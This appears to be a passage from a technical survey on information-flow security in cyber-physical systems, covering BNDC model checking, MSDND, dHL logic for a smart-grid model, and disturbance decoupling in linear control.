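CoPS is a program that explores the states of an SPA model and tests it for BNDC and related properties. *Model-checking BNDC Properties in Cyber-physical Systems* (Akella and McMillin, 2009) applies CoPS to the pipeline problem, and Akella's thesis gives the code. To keep the model finite, Akella lets f_A and f_B take only the values 0, k/2 and k. This gives nine combinations, and the conservation law determines f_C for each. A and C can change their flows without changing B's. For example, if A takes k/2 more and C draws k/2 more from the supplier, B's meter reading stays the same.

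CoPS reported that BNDC holds in all four versions that Akella tried, and he concludes that operators can in practice establish a protected flow. The physical idea is sound, but the CoPS results do not support it. Akella's code lists every change and every physical adjustment, including B's, as a high action, and it blocks the flow readings, which are the only other actions. No low action remains, so the observer sees nothing on either side of the BNDC formula. The two sides therefore match trivially, and any model with these labels would pass.

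The sizes of the explored models show that the conservation law played no part either. In the first version, the processes for A and C each have three states and the process for B has two. All of them halt before they reach the list of flow combinations. Three independent processes of these sizes have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 joint states, the number CoPS reported. In the last version, with five flow levels, A and C each pick one of 25 combinations and halt before they read a flow value. Their processes have 27 states each, which gives 27 × 27 × 2 = 1,458 joint states, again the reported number. The failure that Akella found by hand is therefore the more informative result.

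### Hiding one event with another

In 2010, Gamage, McMillin and Roth turned the idea behind A and C's cooperation into a general method called event compensation, in which a second action cancels the visible change that a secret action would cause. Gamage and McMillin (2009) had already noted in *Nondeducibility-Based Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* that actions on parallel branches of an electrical circuit can hide each other.

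A 12-volt source feeds two parallel branches with resistances of 2 and 4 ohms. The branches carry 6 and 3 amperes, so a meter at the source reads 9. If a secret adjustment raises the first resistance to 3 ohms, that branch carries only 4 amperes and the meter drops to 7. If someone lowers the second resistance to 2.4 ohms at the same time, the second branch carries 5 amperes and the meter still reads 9.

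The method has several drawbacks. The customer on the second branch now receives 5 amperes instead of 3, whether or not they wanted the extra power, and a meter on that branch shows the compensation. The second device must also know about the first device's secret action to respond to it, so the secret has to be shared more widely than before. And the compensation has to happen every time, because a single drop to 7 amperes would reveal to the observer that a resistance had changed.

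Timing is harder still in a plant that reacts slowly. In the two rooms, suppose that the controller switches on the heater in room 1 at u = 1 and that the heater in room 2 compensates by reducing v by one third of a degree per hour. In the long run the two effects on room 2 cancel exactly. But the reduction in v acts immediately, while the extra heat from room 1 takes hours to build up. The change in room 2 is

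x₂(t) = (10/3)(e^(−0.2t) − e^(−0.1t)),

which means that the room is 0.83 degrees colder after about seven hours and only then recovers. To hide the heater completely, v would have to fall gradually, in proportion to the rise in x₁. Room 2 would also need at least one third of a degree per hour of heating to give up, or else a cooler. An event model that compares only the settled states before and after would count the single reduction as perfect compensation.

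### Nondeducibility as a weakness

BNDC sorts all actions into high and low. In *Multiple security domain nondeducibility in cyber-physical systems*, Howser (2014) argues that this division fits physical systems badly because their security domains overlap and have no natural order. Howser and McMillin therefore developed *multiple security domain nondeducibility* (MSDND), which is defined by what a particular agent can find out.

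The model consists of yes/no variables. A *world* w is one combination of their values, and W is the set of all worlds. A valuation function V₁ⁱ(w) gives the value of the variable s₁ in world w as agent i can determine it. If no such function exists, i cannot find out. The definition is

MSDND = ∃w ∈ W : [w ⊢ □(s₁ xor s₂)] ∧ [w ⊨ (∄V₁ⁱ(w) ∧ ∄V₂ⁱ(w))],

where □ means "necessarily". In some world, exactly one of s₁ and s₂ must be true, and agent i cannot determine either. Howser's example is a car that stops obeying its driver. Either the traction control or the manufacturer's remote service has taken over, and the driver cannot tell which.

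Howser (2015), in *Using Information Flow Methods to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, requires the condition to hold in every world instead of only one. This stricter version is better for protecting a secret, because a system that reveals the secret in all worlds but one would still pass the weaker version. The weaker version is better for detecting when an operator cannot know the state of a plant, since even one such world is a problem.

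Howser proves that every case of Sutherland's nondeducibility can be expressed as a case of MSDND, although the converse does not always hold. In Sutherland's definition, the system's possible runs determine what the observer can infer. In MSDND, the analyst decides which valuation functions exist, so the definition gives the right answer only if the analyst has included the relevant physics. An analyst who notes that B has no access to A's meter might conclude that B cannot determine A's flow, and overlook the calculation f_C − f_B.

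Howser and McMillin's most interesting use of the definition reverses the usual roles. Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges for enriching uranium. In Howser's simplified account, it sat between a centrifuge's speed sensor and the controller. It first recorded normal messages, and later replayed them while the centrifuge ran at the wrong speed. Let φ be the statement that the speed is within the correct range. Howser's proof uses a logic of belief, information and trust that Liau had devised, and its main axiom is that an agent who receives a report of φ from a source it trusts will believe φ. The attack then takes four steps:

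1. The speed is wrong, and the sensor reports this.
2. Stuxnet intercepts the report and tells the controller that φ is true.
3. The controller trusts the sensor line, so it accepts φ and takes no corrective action.
4. The monitoring station accepts the controller's report, and the operator accepts what the station displays.

The controller receives the same message when the speed is right, so the message gives it no information about the speed. Howser concludes that φ is nondeducible for the controller, the monitoring station and the operator. The controller does have a valuation function, but Howser counts it as missing because it always returns "true" and so is not correct. Nondeducibility here protects the attacker, so in *Using Information-Flow Methods to Analyze the Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Howser and McMillin (2017) treat a disrupted information flow as a sign of an integrity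 vulnerability.

Howser proposes making the plant's state deducible again by fitting the centrifuge with a physical speedometer that has no connection to the infected controller. The operator then has a correct valuation function for φ and can discover the attack if they distrust the screen enough to check the speedometer. Because people often trust the screen, Howser also suggests wiring the speedometer directly to a siren and a flashing light.

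### Checking reports against a conservation law

A conservation law gives an operator an extra check on meter readings. Suppose an attacker replays an old reading of 60 from A's meter while A actually takes 70. The meters at B and C read 40 and 110. Since 60 + 40 is not 110, the operator knows that at least one reading is false. The operator can thus detect the attack with the same equation that let an outsider infer A's valve change, but cannot tell from it which meter is wrong. An attacker who also controls the meter at C can avoid detection by this check by reporting 100 there.

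Howser studies this problem in a neighbourhood where houses trade surplus solar or battery power, as the designers of the FREEDM smart grid envisaged. Houses 1 and 3 each agree to supply 4 units to house 2, which then uses 8 more, but house 3 never supplies its share. The power on the shared line rises by 4 instead of 8, so everyone can see that one supplier cheated. But each house's meter is private and both suppliers' messages look the same, so the others cannot tell which one cheated.

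To find the culprit, Howser uses a balance for each house. For house j, between neighbours i and k, it is

P_ij + P_j − P_jk = 0 ± ε,

where P_j is the power that house j adds to the line, P_ij and P_jk are the flows in the line on either side, and ε allows for small variations. A verifier calculates the two flows from voltages and phase angles that the houses report. If 10 units flow in from one side, 10 flow out on the other, and house j claims to supply 4, the balance is off by 4.

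A cheating house could hide by falsifying several readings at once, so that the pattern of failed balances could also be explained by another house lying. Howser finds that any house in a group of three can hide in this way, and that in a row of seven only the middle house cannot. Even the middle house may be able to hide, though. Howser assumes that if the middle house falsifies its voltage and phase angle, the balances of both its neighbours fail. But the house could choose the two false values so that the calculated flow on one side stays correct. Only one neighbour's balance would then fail, as if that neighbour had lied about its own supply.

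In *Multiple Security Domain Nondeducibility Air Traffic Surveillance Systems*, Thudimilla and McMillin (2017) apply the approach to a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. They determine when an observer can deduce the true state and, when the observer cannot, which further inputs and facts about flight physics the observer needs.

### Joining secure parts

Akella warns that the computers and the physical equipment may each satisfy a security policy while their combination violates it. Joining two physical networks can break nondeducibility in the same way. When only the flow at C is public, the junction on its own satisfies nondeducibility for A's flow, because B's flow is unknown. A company that distributes B's gas and publishes how much it receives also reveals nothing about A on its own. Once a pipe connects the company to the junction, however, anyone can subtract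 the published 40 from the 110 at C and obtain A's 70.

BNDC does not prevent this. The "compositions" in its name are with high processes, and it protects a system against any high process that might join it. Here, the distribution company makes public a flow that the analysis of the junction treated as hidden. A physical link preserves nondeducibility only if the new part gives the observer no useful information about whatever masked the secret. The analyst has to examine the joined system to know this, which removes much of the benefit of checking its parts separately. Akella considers compositional checking essential for large networks but leaves its application to them for future work.

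### Exact quantities and exact times

An event model also limits what the observer can measure. For circuits, Gamage and McMillin assume that the observer learns only whether a voltage or current went up or down, that the circuit is always in a steady state, and that only one resistance changes at a time. Under these assumptions, they calculate that n − 1 cooperating observers can identify every change among n adjustable resistors in series, for n ≥ 3, and that n observers can do so for n resistors in parallel.

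Exact readings can reduce these numbers. In the parallel circuit above, the source current falls whichever resistance rises, so the direction of the change does not identify the branch. But if each device changes its resistance in steps of 1 ohm, the current falls from 9 to 7 amperes when the first resistance rises and to 8.4 when the second does, so one observer with an accurate ammeter can tell which resistance rose.

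Gamage and McMillin also wrongly claim that, in a circuit with two resistors in series, no number of observers can tell a rise in one resistance from a rise in the other. They reason that either rise lowers the voltage between the resistors. With a 12-volt source and two 1-ohm resistors, that voltage starts at 6 volts. Doubling the resistance nearer the source lowers it to 4 volts, while doubling the other raises it to 8. One observer with a voltmeter and an ammeter can therefore identify every change, even from only the directions in which the two readings move.

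An observer with exact readings can infer any secret that one with crude readings can, and might infer more. A verdict of "insecure" therefore also holds for observers with more precise instruments than the model assumes, but a verdict of "secure" holds only for those whose instruments are no more precise. Assuming that only one change happens at a time can instead make the system look leakier than it is, because a second unknown change might mask the first.

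The timing of meter readings matters as much as the quantities measured. Akella's model treats gas as incompressible, so a change appears everywhere at once. In a real pipeline, a pressure change travels at roughly 400 metres per second. If a valve between two meters 60 kilometres apart causes a change that one meter registers 75 seconds before the other, the valve is 15 kilometres from the first meter. Howser notes a similar clue in the Stuxnet attack, where recording each message before passing it on causes a small delay that a system with precise timing might detect. A continuous-time analysis later found a leak in the FREEDM grid that an event model had missed.

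## A logic for information flow in continuous time

The event models of the FREEDM grid leave out clocks and exact quantities, so they cannot rule out leaks through either. In *A Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid-Dynamic Information Flow*, Bohrer and Platzer (2018) instead model the grid as a hybrid program with real-valued power and charge, and assume that the attacker can read a clock. To reason about this program, they introduce dHL, an extension of differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic behind formulas such as [a]P.

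### Names for states

A dL formula is true or false in a single state. The formula [a]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of a from that state, and ⟨a⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. Neither can directly compare the end states of two runs, which reasoning about information flow requires.

dHL therefore adds names for whole states, where a state gives a value to every variable. If s is such a name, then:

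- `s`, used as a formula, is true only in the state s.
- `@s P` means that P is true in the state s, and `@s x` is the value of x there.
- `↓s P` gives the current state the name s and then checks P.
- `∀s : W` and `∃s : W` mean "for every state s" and "for some state s".

Logicians call a logic with such names a hybrid logic, a term unrelated to hybrid systems. The programs of dHL are the hybrid programs described earlier, with one more command, `x := ∗`, which gives x an arbitrary real value.

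### The definition

Let R(i, j) mean that the states i and j agree on everything public. A program α satisfies nondeducibility if

∀i₁, i₂, o₁ : W ( @i₁⟨α⟩o₁ ∧ R(i₁, i₂) → @i₂⟨α⟩ ↓o₂ R(o₁, o₂) ).

From left to right, the formula reads as follows:

- `∀i₁, i₂, o₁ : W`: take any two starting states i₁ and i₂ and any end state o₁.
- `@i₁⟨α⟩o₁`: suppose that some run of α from i₁ ends in o₁,
- `∧ R(i₁, i₂)`: and that the observer cannot tell i₁ from i₂.
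- `→ @i₂⟨α⟩`: then some run of α from i₂ ends in a state,
- `↓o₂`: which we call o₂,
- `R(o₁, o₂)`: that the observer cannot tell from o₁.

The observer's final reading is consistent with every secret starting value that was consistent with the first reading. The secrets are the private values at the start. Anything the program chooses later, such as a household's demand for the next hour, could also explain the reading and can therefore mask a secret.

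In their slides, Bohrer and Platzer give the example of a diesel generator that feeds a grid:

```
( (p := 0 ∪ (p := ∗; ?(Fuel > 0 ∧ 0 ≤ p ≤ maxp)));
  {Fuel' = -p, gr' = p & Fuel ≥ 0} )*
```

Here p is the generator's power and gr is the total energy delivered. By the definition, someone who watches gr can detect the fuel level, which answers the question posed in the slides. If i₁ has 10 units of fuel and i₂ has 5, a run from i₁ can raise gr by 10 but no run from i₂ can. An observer who sees gr rise by 10 learns that the tank held at least 10 units. They never learn an upper limit, because the generator can stay idle however much fuel it has.

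### Matching one run with another

To prove nondeducibility, one has to find a matching run from i₂ for every run from i₁. The usual technique is *bisimulation*, which works like the unwinding conditions except that one may choose the second run's steps to match the first's. Bohrer and Platzer prove the basic axioms of dHL sound on paper and derive rules for bisimulation from them.

For a loop, it is enough to match a single pass. If, from any two states related by R, every pass of α from one has a matching pass from the other that ends in related states, then any number of passes can be matched.

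For a sequence α; β, one chooses a relation between the intermediate states, then shows that α leads to states related in this way and that β leads from such states to states that look alike. The intermediate relation may require more agreement than the observer can see. In the grid example, the two controllers should set the same grid power and the same rate of change, because the physics turns a difference in rate into a difference in power.

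The rule for a choice α ∪ β matches runs that take the same branch. This is sufficient but not always possible, so a proof may have to match a run with one that takes the other branch.

The rule for a differential equation replaces the equation with its solution. The clock is public, so both runs last the same amount of time, and the rule compares the two solutions at the same moment.

As printed, this last rule does not require the second run to satisfy the condition on the continuous phase, such as Fuel ≥ 0. In the generator, two runs with equal p and equal gr have equal solutions for gr, so the printed rule would allow one to conclude that the phase is matched, even though the second run may run out of fuel first. A sound proof must also show that the condition stays true throughout the second run.

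### Translation into ordinary dL

Any dHL formula without placeholders for arbitrary programs or formulas has an equivalent dL formula. The translation gives each named state its own copy of every variable. `↓s P` becomes "store the current values in the copies for s, then check P", and `@s P` becomes "load the copies for s, then check P". A quantifier over states becomes a quantifier over a list of real numbers.

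The truth of a formula can depend on variables it never mentions. For example, `⟨x := ∗⟩s` means that one can reach the state s by changing x alone. This would always be true if x were the only variable, but it is false if s differs from the current state in some other variable. Bohrer and Platzer prove that one spare variable is enough to represent all the unmentioned ones.

The number of copies is the number of variables times the number of named states. Both can grow in proportion to the length of the formula, so the size of the translation can grow with the square of that length. The grid model below has 21 variables, including its three fixed parameters. With the spare variable and the four states in the definition, the translation needs 22 × 4 = 88 copies.

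A computer can handle the quadratic growth without serious difficulty. Bohrer and Platzer mainly object that the translation makes proofs hard for people to follow and does not cover formulas with placeholders. Most of dHL's own axioms contain placeholders, and so do proofs that replace one program by a more specific one.

### The FREEDM model

Each of the two transformers serves a household and has a battery and a local source, such as solar panels. A shared line connects both to the main grid. For transformer i, the net demand is

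nᵢ = dᵢ − (rᵢ + pᵢ),

where dᵢ is the household's demand, rᵢ is local generation and pᵢ is the power that arrives over the shared line. Bᵢ is the battery's charge, Bmax is its capacity, and bᵢ is the power flowing into it. The observer sees only the time t and the power gr drawn from the main grid. A negative gr means that the transformers are selling power.

In each round, the demands and the generation take arbitrary non-negative values. If one transformer has a net demand above a threshold while the other has a surplus, the controller *migrates* power, so that the flow from the second to the first grows at a constant rate maxm. The controller then sets gr to zero and decides for each transformer whether to use the battery or the grid. Without the terms for migration, that decision is

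```
if ((n ≤ 0 ∧ B < Bmax) ∨ (n > 0 ∧ B > 0)) { b := -n }
else { b := 0; gr := gr + n }
```

The battery stores any surplus unless it is full and covers any shortfall unless it is empty. The grid absorbs or supplies the rest.

### The leak

Suppose both batteries are full and the first house has a surplus of 2 kilowatts, so n₁ = −2 and n₂ = 0. The controller cannot store the surplus, so it sells the power, and gr = −2. If the batteries were half full, it would store the surplus, and gr would be 0. A sale immediately after a decision therefore reveals that at least one battery is full. Bohrer and Platzer note that a high charge is associated with thermal runaway, in which a battery can explode, so an attacker could use the sale to pick a target.

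The sign of gr differs between their text and their program. According to the text, a positive gr reveals a full battery. In the printed program, drawing power from the grid indicates an empty battery and selling power to it indicates a full one. The same error affects their proof that the controller is insecure. They assume full batteries and a net demand of 1 at each transformer and conclude that gr is positive, but the printed controller would meet that demand from the batteries and leave gr at 0. The proof works if each transformer instead has a surplus of 1, which gives gr = −2. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the model for their checker, they subtracted n from gr instead of adding it, so a rising gr does indicate a full battery in their version.

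The proof compares full batteries with half-full ones at time zero, before the charge can change. The timing matters because the model sets no limit on generation, so a half-full battery could fill up in any positive amount of time and the house could then start to sell. A single reading taken later is therefore compatible with every initial charge, although a sale may still reveal that a battery is full at that moment. The controller violates the definition only through readings taken at time zero.

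### The repair

Bohrer and Platzer remove the leak by letting the controller use the grid even when the battery has room:

```
( ?((B < Bmax) ∨ (n > 0 ∧ B > 0)); b := -n )
∪ ( b := 0; gr := gr + n )
```

A sale no longer proves that a battery is full, because the controller may have chosen to sell.

The security proof has to show that any final reading is possible from any initial charge. Suppose that a run from full batteries ends with gr = −2. A second run starts with half-full batteries, and 1 kilowatt arrives at the first transformer over the shared line. The first household uses no power and its panels produce 1 kilowatt, so n₁ = 0 − (1 + 1) = −2. The second transformer has n₂ = 0. There is no migration and both transformers use the grid, so the batteries do not change and their charge stays non-negative, as required. The second run can therefore last as long as the first, and it ends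 with gr = −2.

This recipe works for any final reading g, with n₁ = g. However long and complicated the first run was, a second run with a single round and a constant gr can end in the same reading. Bohrer and Platzer instead argue round by round and try to match both gr and its rate of change at the start of each continuous phase. In the case that their paper works out, the first transformer uses the grid and the second its battery. Their second run has no migration, so its gr is constant and its rate matches the first run's only if that run has no migration either. The rate-matching step, which would have proved more than the theorem states, therefore fails when the first run has migration. The theorem still holds, because the simpler recipe proves it.

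The recipe also depends on the household's surplus being hidden. An observer may be able to estimate the surplus, for example from the weather and the size of the panels. If the house has 2 kilowatts to spare and sells nothing, the observer can tell that the power is going into the battery, which is therefore not full. The repaired controller permits this run, but with a full battery it would have had to sell the surplus.

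For an actual device, Bohrer and Platzer suggest making the choice at random. How often the device chooses the grid affects how much an observer can infer. Suppose that the battery is full 10 per cent of the time when there is a surplus. If the controller sells the surplus only 1 per cent of the time when the battery has room, an observer who sees a sale can be about 92 per cent sure that the battery is full. If it sells half the time, the observer can be only about 18 per cent sure, but the house loses half of the power it could have stored. Both controllers satisfy nondeducibility, because the definition ignores probability.

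### Losing the property by removing choices

Every run of the leaky controller is also a run of the repaired one. When the leaky controller uses the battery, either n ≤ 0 and B < Bmax, or n > 0 and B > 0. Either case passes the repaired controller's test, so the repaired controller may use the battery too. When the leaky controller uses the grid, the repaired one may too, because its second branch has no test. The programs are otherwise identical.

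The leaky controller is therefore a legitimate implementation of the repaired one. A programmer who is given the repaired model and sensibly uses the battery whenever possible will write the leaky program. As with Clarkson and Schneider's secret bit, this refinement preserves the safety properties but not secrecy. Bohrer and Platzer's slides summarise the problem as "Determinism helps attackers!" and call it the refinement paradox.

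Bounding the inputs of the three-line program x + y had the same effect. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), which presents a logic for proving and disproving such properties of ordinary programs, gives a similar example in which a program masks a secret h by adding an arbitrary integer y. If y is limited to at most 9, an observer who sees a sum of 20 learns that h is at least 11.

The problem arises because dHL's ⟨α⟩ treats all free choices alike. Some belong to the environment, such as household demand, and will still be open when the system runs. Others belong to the controller's designer, who will eventually settle them, so only the environment's choices can be relied on to mask a secret. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) at least separates free choices from inputs by treating a discrete system as a game. One player makes the system's free choices and two others supply the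 secret and public inputs. The system is secure if the first player has a strategy for building the matching run step by step without knowing how the other run will continue. In dHL's definition, the matching run may depend on all of the other run.

### End states and whole trajectories

Bohrer and Platzer describe an attacker who can observe time and physical quantities continuously. Their definition, however, compares only the public values at the end of each run. The following program, with x and t public and h secret, shows the difference:

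```
x := ∗; {x' = h, t' = 1}
```

The program satisfies nondeducibility because, if one run ends with x = 7 after two hours, a run with any other h can start from x = 7 − 2h and also reach 7 after two hours. But anyone who watches x for those two hours sees a straight line with slope h, and so learns h.

The free choice of end time does not solve this. The formula covers runs of every length, so it guarantees that each single reading has an explanation under every secret, but different readings from the same run may need different explanations. One can make the definition stricter by adding a second reading to the program:

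```
x := ∗; {x' = h, t' = 1}; y := x; s := t; {x' = h, t' = 1}
```

If y and s are public too, the observer can calculate h = (x − y)/(t − s), so the program correctly fails the definition.

The repaired grid controller has a leak of this kind. Suppose the threshold is 2 kilowatts and maxm is 1 kilowatt per hour, with n₁ = 3 and n₂ = −1. The second transformer starts to send power to the first. If the first buys its shortfall from the grid while the second stores its surplus, which requires room in the second battery, gr starts at 3 and falls by 1 every hour. If both batteries are full, the second transformer has to sell its surplus. Then, if the first transformer buys from the grid, gr stays at 2 because migration reduces purchases and sales equally. If the first transformer uses its battery instead, gr starts at −1 and rises. So gr cannot start by falling at rate maxm when both batteries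 are full.

After one hour, the falling curve and the constant one are both at 2, so an observer who reads the meter only then learns nothing. An observer who recorded the whole hour knows that at least one battery had room at the start. In practice, this leak is minor, because a battery at 99 per cent has room, and a controller with full batteries could imitate the falling curve with many small steps that a real meter might not detect. But it shows that the theorem does not cover the continuous observer whom Bohrer and Platzer have in mind. They conclude that only the battery controller needs randomness and that the deterministic migration rule is safe, but they have shown this only for an observer who takes a single reading.

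### Earlier definitions and later tools

Prabhakar and Köpf had already used the stricter comparison in 2013, requiring the public variables to agree throughout both runs, and Nguyen and colleagues did the same in 2019. Both definitions are for deterministic systems and demand noninterference, which the grid could never satisfy because gr has to respond to the households' demand. Bohrer and Platzer chose nondeducibility because they consider it the strongest property one can hope for in many nondeterministic systems.

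Bohrer and Platzer present dHL as the first logic for verifying information flow in hybrid models, and their grid proof as the first information-flow proof for such a model. Bohrer's project page, *Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems Information Flow*, goes further and claims the first notion of information flow that accounts for mixed discrete and continuous dynamics. But the 2013 definition is such a notion, and Lanotte and colleagues published a logic for information flow in hybrid systems in 2004. Bohrer and Platzer cite neither work. They can more safely claim a set of proof rules that can establish both security and insecurity, and a detailed continuous model of a real grid design to try them on. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 2013 work had no practical application. The project page also more cautiously describes dHL as the first logic its author knows of that uses named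 states for properties of several runs.

In 2018, dHL had no software of its own, but Bohrer and Platzer planned to build it into KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL. Other work added some of its ideas to the prover. *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2019) describes Kaisar, a proof language in KeYmaera X that lets a proof refer by name to earlier states of a program, and uses it for safety proofs, with a parachute and a ground robot as examples. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues) adds rules to KeYmaera X for comparing two systems.

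Others have preferred methods that take less effort. Nguyen and colleagues called dHL impressive but too laborious for larger systems. Their own checker takes far less work, but it would reject both the repaired grid controller and the leaky one, because both compute the public gr from private demand. The taint tracking that Amir-Mohammadian proposed in 2021 covers only direct flows.

### Nondeducibility as an integrity property

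The repair made the grid secure by adding runs. This can help against an observer who wants to learn something, because each new run is another possible explanation for what they see. But adding runs cannot prevent an effect, because all the old runs are still there. After the repair, a full battery still forces a surplus onto the grid.

The following program makes the point without any physics. An untrusted controller supplies a command u, and w is the setting of a valve that it is not supposed to affect:

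```
w := u ∪ w := ∗
```

The program satisfies dHL's definition with u as the source and w as the observed variable, because the second branch could have produced any final value of w under any other u. Yet in every run that takes the first branch, the command completely determines the valve setting. The definition does not limit how often the first branch is taken, and an implementer may drop the second.

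Masking by a physical disturbance is just as unreliable. In `v := ∗; w := u + v`, an unpredictable disturbance v masks a fixed command u, as y masked x in the three-line program. But a controller that measures v before it acts can choose u = 3 − v and set the valve to exactly 3. Wittbold and Johnson's objection about sources that react to what they see therefore also applies to integrity. The definition detects the manipulation only if the model includes the controller's rule for computing u, with the target of 3 as a secret starting value. For an AI controller, it may not be possible to write that rule down in a usable form.

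Confinement needs a formula about every run from the second state, with the lengths of the runs matched:

∀i₁, i₂, o₁ : W ( @i₁⟨α⟩o₁ ∧ S(i₁, i₂) → @i₂[α] ↓o₂ (@o₁t = @o₂t → @o₁x₂ = @o₂x₂) ).

Here S(i₁, i₂) means that the two starting states agree on everything except the command u. Bohrer and Platzer expect dHL to support noninterference as well as nondeducibility, and this formula can be written in dHL. If α is the continuous phase of the two rooms, with u and v constant, the formula is false, because two runs whose commands differ by 1 have values of x₂ that differ by 1.00 degree after ten hours.

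The formula also requires the model to fix the other parties' choices in advance, as starting values or as input signals like those of Prabhakar and Köpf, so that only u differs between the two runs. If α instead contains `v := ∗` for the heating in room 2, the formula fails even when the wall is a perfect insulator, because the two runs may choose different values of v. Free choices like this, which could offer another explanation for an effect under nondeducibility, now look like effects themselves.

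## Exact decoupling in linear control systems

When a plant's equations are linear, you can check whether the confinement formula holds with a few matrix multiplications. Control engineers had the theory for this by 1970, twelve years before Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for computers. The engineers also studied whether a second controller could cancel an unwanted effect. The input they studied was usually a disturbance, such as wind on an aircraft, but the mathematics applies to any input, including one an opponent chooses.

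### A finite test for influence

Write the plant as

x′ = Ax + Bu,  z = Cx,

where x lists the n state variables, u is the source's input and z is what the observer sees. For the two rooms, with u as the source and x₂ as the protected variable,

A = [ −0.15 0.05 ; 0.05 −0.15 ],  B = [ 1 ; 0 ],  C = [ 0 1 ].

As before, subtract the equations of two runs that differ only in u. The difference in z is

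δz(t) = ∫₀ᵗ C e^(A(t−s)) B δu(s) ds.

The source has no effect on z exactly when C e^(At) B is zero for every t ≥ 0. If it were non-zero at some t, a short pulse of u would change z a time t later. Expanding the exponential gives

C e^(At) B = CB + CAB·t + CA²B·t²/2 + …,

and a power series is zero for all t only if every coefficient is zero. So the test is

CAᵏB = 0 for k = 0, 1, 2, …

It is enough to check k up to n − 1, because by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem every higher power of A is a linear combination of A⁰, …, Aⁿ⁻¹.

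In the two rooms, CB = 0 but CAB = 0.05, so the heater affects room 2. The first non-zero coefficient also determines how the effect begins. With u = 1, x₂ initially rises by about 0.05·t²/2, which gives 0.025 degrees after an hour. The exact value is 0.023.

The heat pump passes the test, although it failed the labelling rules. Its B has entries 1, 0 and −1 for rooms 1, 2 and 3, and AB = −0.15B. Every CAᵏB is therefore a multiple of CB, which is zero.

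In the row of fifty rooms, with the heater in the first and the observer in the last, CAᵏB is zero up to k = 48 and equals 0.05⁴⁹ at k = 49. A test for decoupling may therefore need to check all n coefficients. But 0.05⁴⁹ is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴, and a program that treats very small numbers as rounding errors would report that the heater has no effect.

### The test as an unwinding proof

The *unobservable subspace* N consists of the starting states from which z stays at zero when all inputs are zero. These are the states x with Cx = CAx = … = CAⁿ⁻¹x = 0. Equivalently, N is the largest subspace that A maps into itself and on which z = 0. The source has no effect on z exactly when every column of B lies in N.

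Call two states equivalent if their difference lies in N. Rushby's three unwinding conditions then hold for simple reasons:

- Equivalent states give the same z, because z is zero on N.
- The source can push the state only in directions that lie in N, so its input leads to an equivalent state.
- Equivalent states remain equivalent as time passes, because A maps N into itself.

For the heat pump, N consists of the states in which the temperatures of rooms 1 and 3 are equal and opposite and room 2 is at zero. Both x₂ and x₁ + x₃ are zero throughout N. These are the low variables of the earlier relabelling, so we can find them by computing N, without any insight into the building.

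### Cancelling the effect

Now add an input v that belongs to a trusted controller:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Gv.

If the trusted controller measures the state and sets v = Fx, the matrix A becomes A + GF. *Disturbance decoupling* means choosing F so that C(A + GF)ᵏB = 0 for every k. These equations are awkward to solve directly because they contain powers of A + GF. *Controlled and conditioned invariant subspaces in linear system theory* (Basile and Marro, 1969) introduced controlled invariant subspaces, which make it possible to find F without solving the equations directly.

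A subspace V is *controlled invariant* if

AV ⊆ V + im G,

where im G is the set of directions in which v can push the state. From any state in V, the plant may drift out of V, but only in a way that v can correct. This is equivalent to the existence of a matrix F with (A + GF)V ⊆ V. The sum of two controlled invariant subspaces is controlled invariant too, so among those on which z = 0 there is a largest, V\*. Decoupling is possible exactly when

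im B ⊆ V\*.

The condition im B ⊆ V\* is sufficient because some F makes A + GF map V\* into itself. With this F, a state that starts at zero stays in V\* whatever the source u does, and z = 0 there. The condition is also necessary. If some F decouples z from u, the states that u can reach from zero form a subspace that contains im B, that A + GF maps into itself, and on which z = 0. This subspace is controlled invariant, so it lies inside V\*, and so does im B.

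An algorithm finds V\* by removing states that cannot be kept silent. It starts with V₀, the set of all states with z = 0, and repeats

Vᵢ₊₁ = { x in V₀ : Ax in Vᵢ + im G }

until nothing changes. Each step that changes the subspace lowers its dimension by at least one, so the algorithm stops after at most n − 1 such steps.

In the two rooms, v heats room 2, so G = [ 0 ; 1 ], and V₀ consists of the states (x₁, 0). Applying A to such a state gives (−0.15x₁, 0.05x₁). The first component stays within V₀ and v can cancel the second, so V\* = V₀. The heater in room 1 pushes in the direction (1, 0), which lies in V\*, so decoupling is possible. The required feedback is v = −0.05x₁, which leaves

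x₂′ = −0.15x₂.

Room 2 no longer responds to u. If it needs heat, the controller can add a constant, as in v = 3 − 0.05x₁, which holds room 2 at 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature whatever happens in room 1. The event model lacked this gradual compensation.

The cancellation moves the effect of u to other variables. When u rises by 1, room 1 eventually becomes 6.7 degrees warmer, and the trusted controller reduces the heating in room 2 by a third of a degree per hour. If the protected variables include v, for example because the occupant pays for that heater, decoupling is impossible.

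Accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit. Padula and Ntogramatzidis (2018), in *On the well-posedness in the solution of the disturbance decoupling*, say that two groups independently solved the disturbance decoupling problem with controlled invariant subspaces. Marro, Ntogramatzidis and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Control Theory in Geometric Terms*, credit the 1969 paper, which Marro co-wrote, and say that Wonham and Morse's 1970 paper missed controlled invariants.

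### Stability and missing measurements

A feedback that decouples z may leave the rest of the plant unstable. Suppose room 1 contains something that heats itself, so that its own coefficient is +0.02 instead of −0.15. The feedback v = −0.05x₁ still isolates room 2, but room 1 grows hotter without limit and v must fall without limit. An ordinary controller could stabilise the building by cooling room 2 and drawing heat through the wall, but this would change the temperature it is supposed to protect.

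Padula and Ntogramatzidis use the term "fixed poles" for the growth and decay rates that no decoupling feedback can change. Here the fixed pole is the self-heating rate, 0.02. If any fixed pole is unstable, the designer has to choose between stability and exact decoupling.

Exact decoupling also depends on what the trusted controller can measure. A thermometer in room 1 is enough, because the controller can compute −0.05x₁ from its reading. If the only thermometer is in room 2, exact decoupling is impossible, because the controller cannot detect the heater next door until room 2 has already warmed. The general condition for controllers with incomplete measurements compares V\* with a second subspace, which describes how much of the source's effect the measurements leave unknown.

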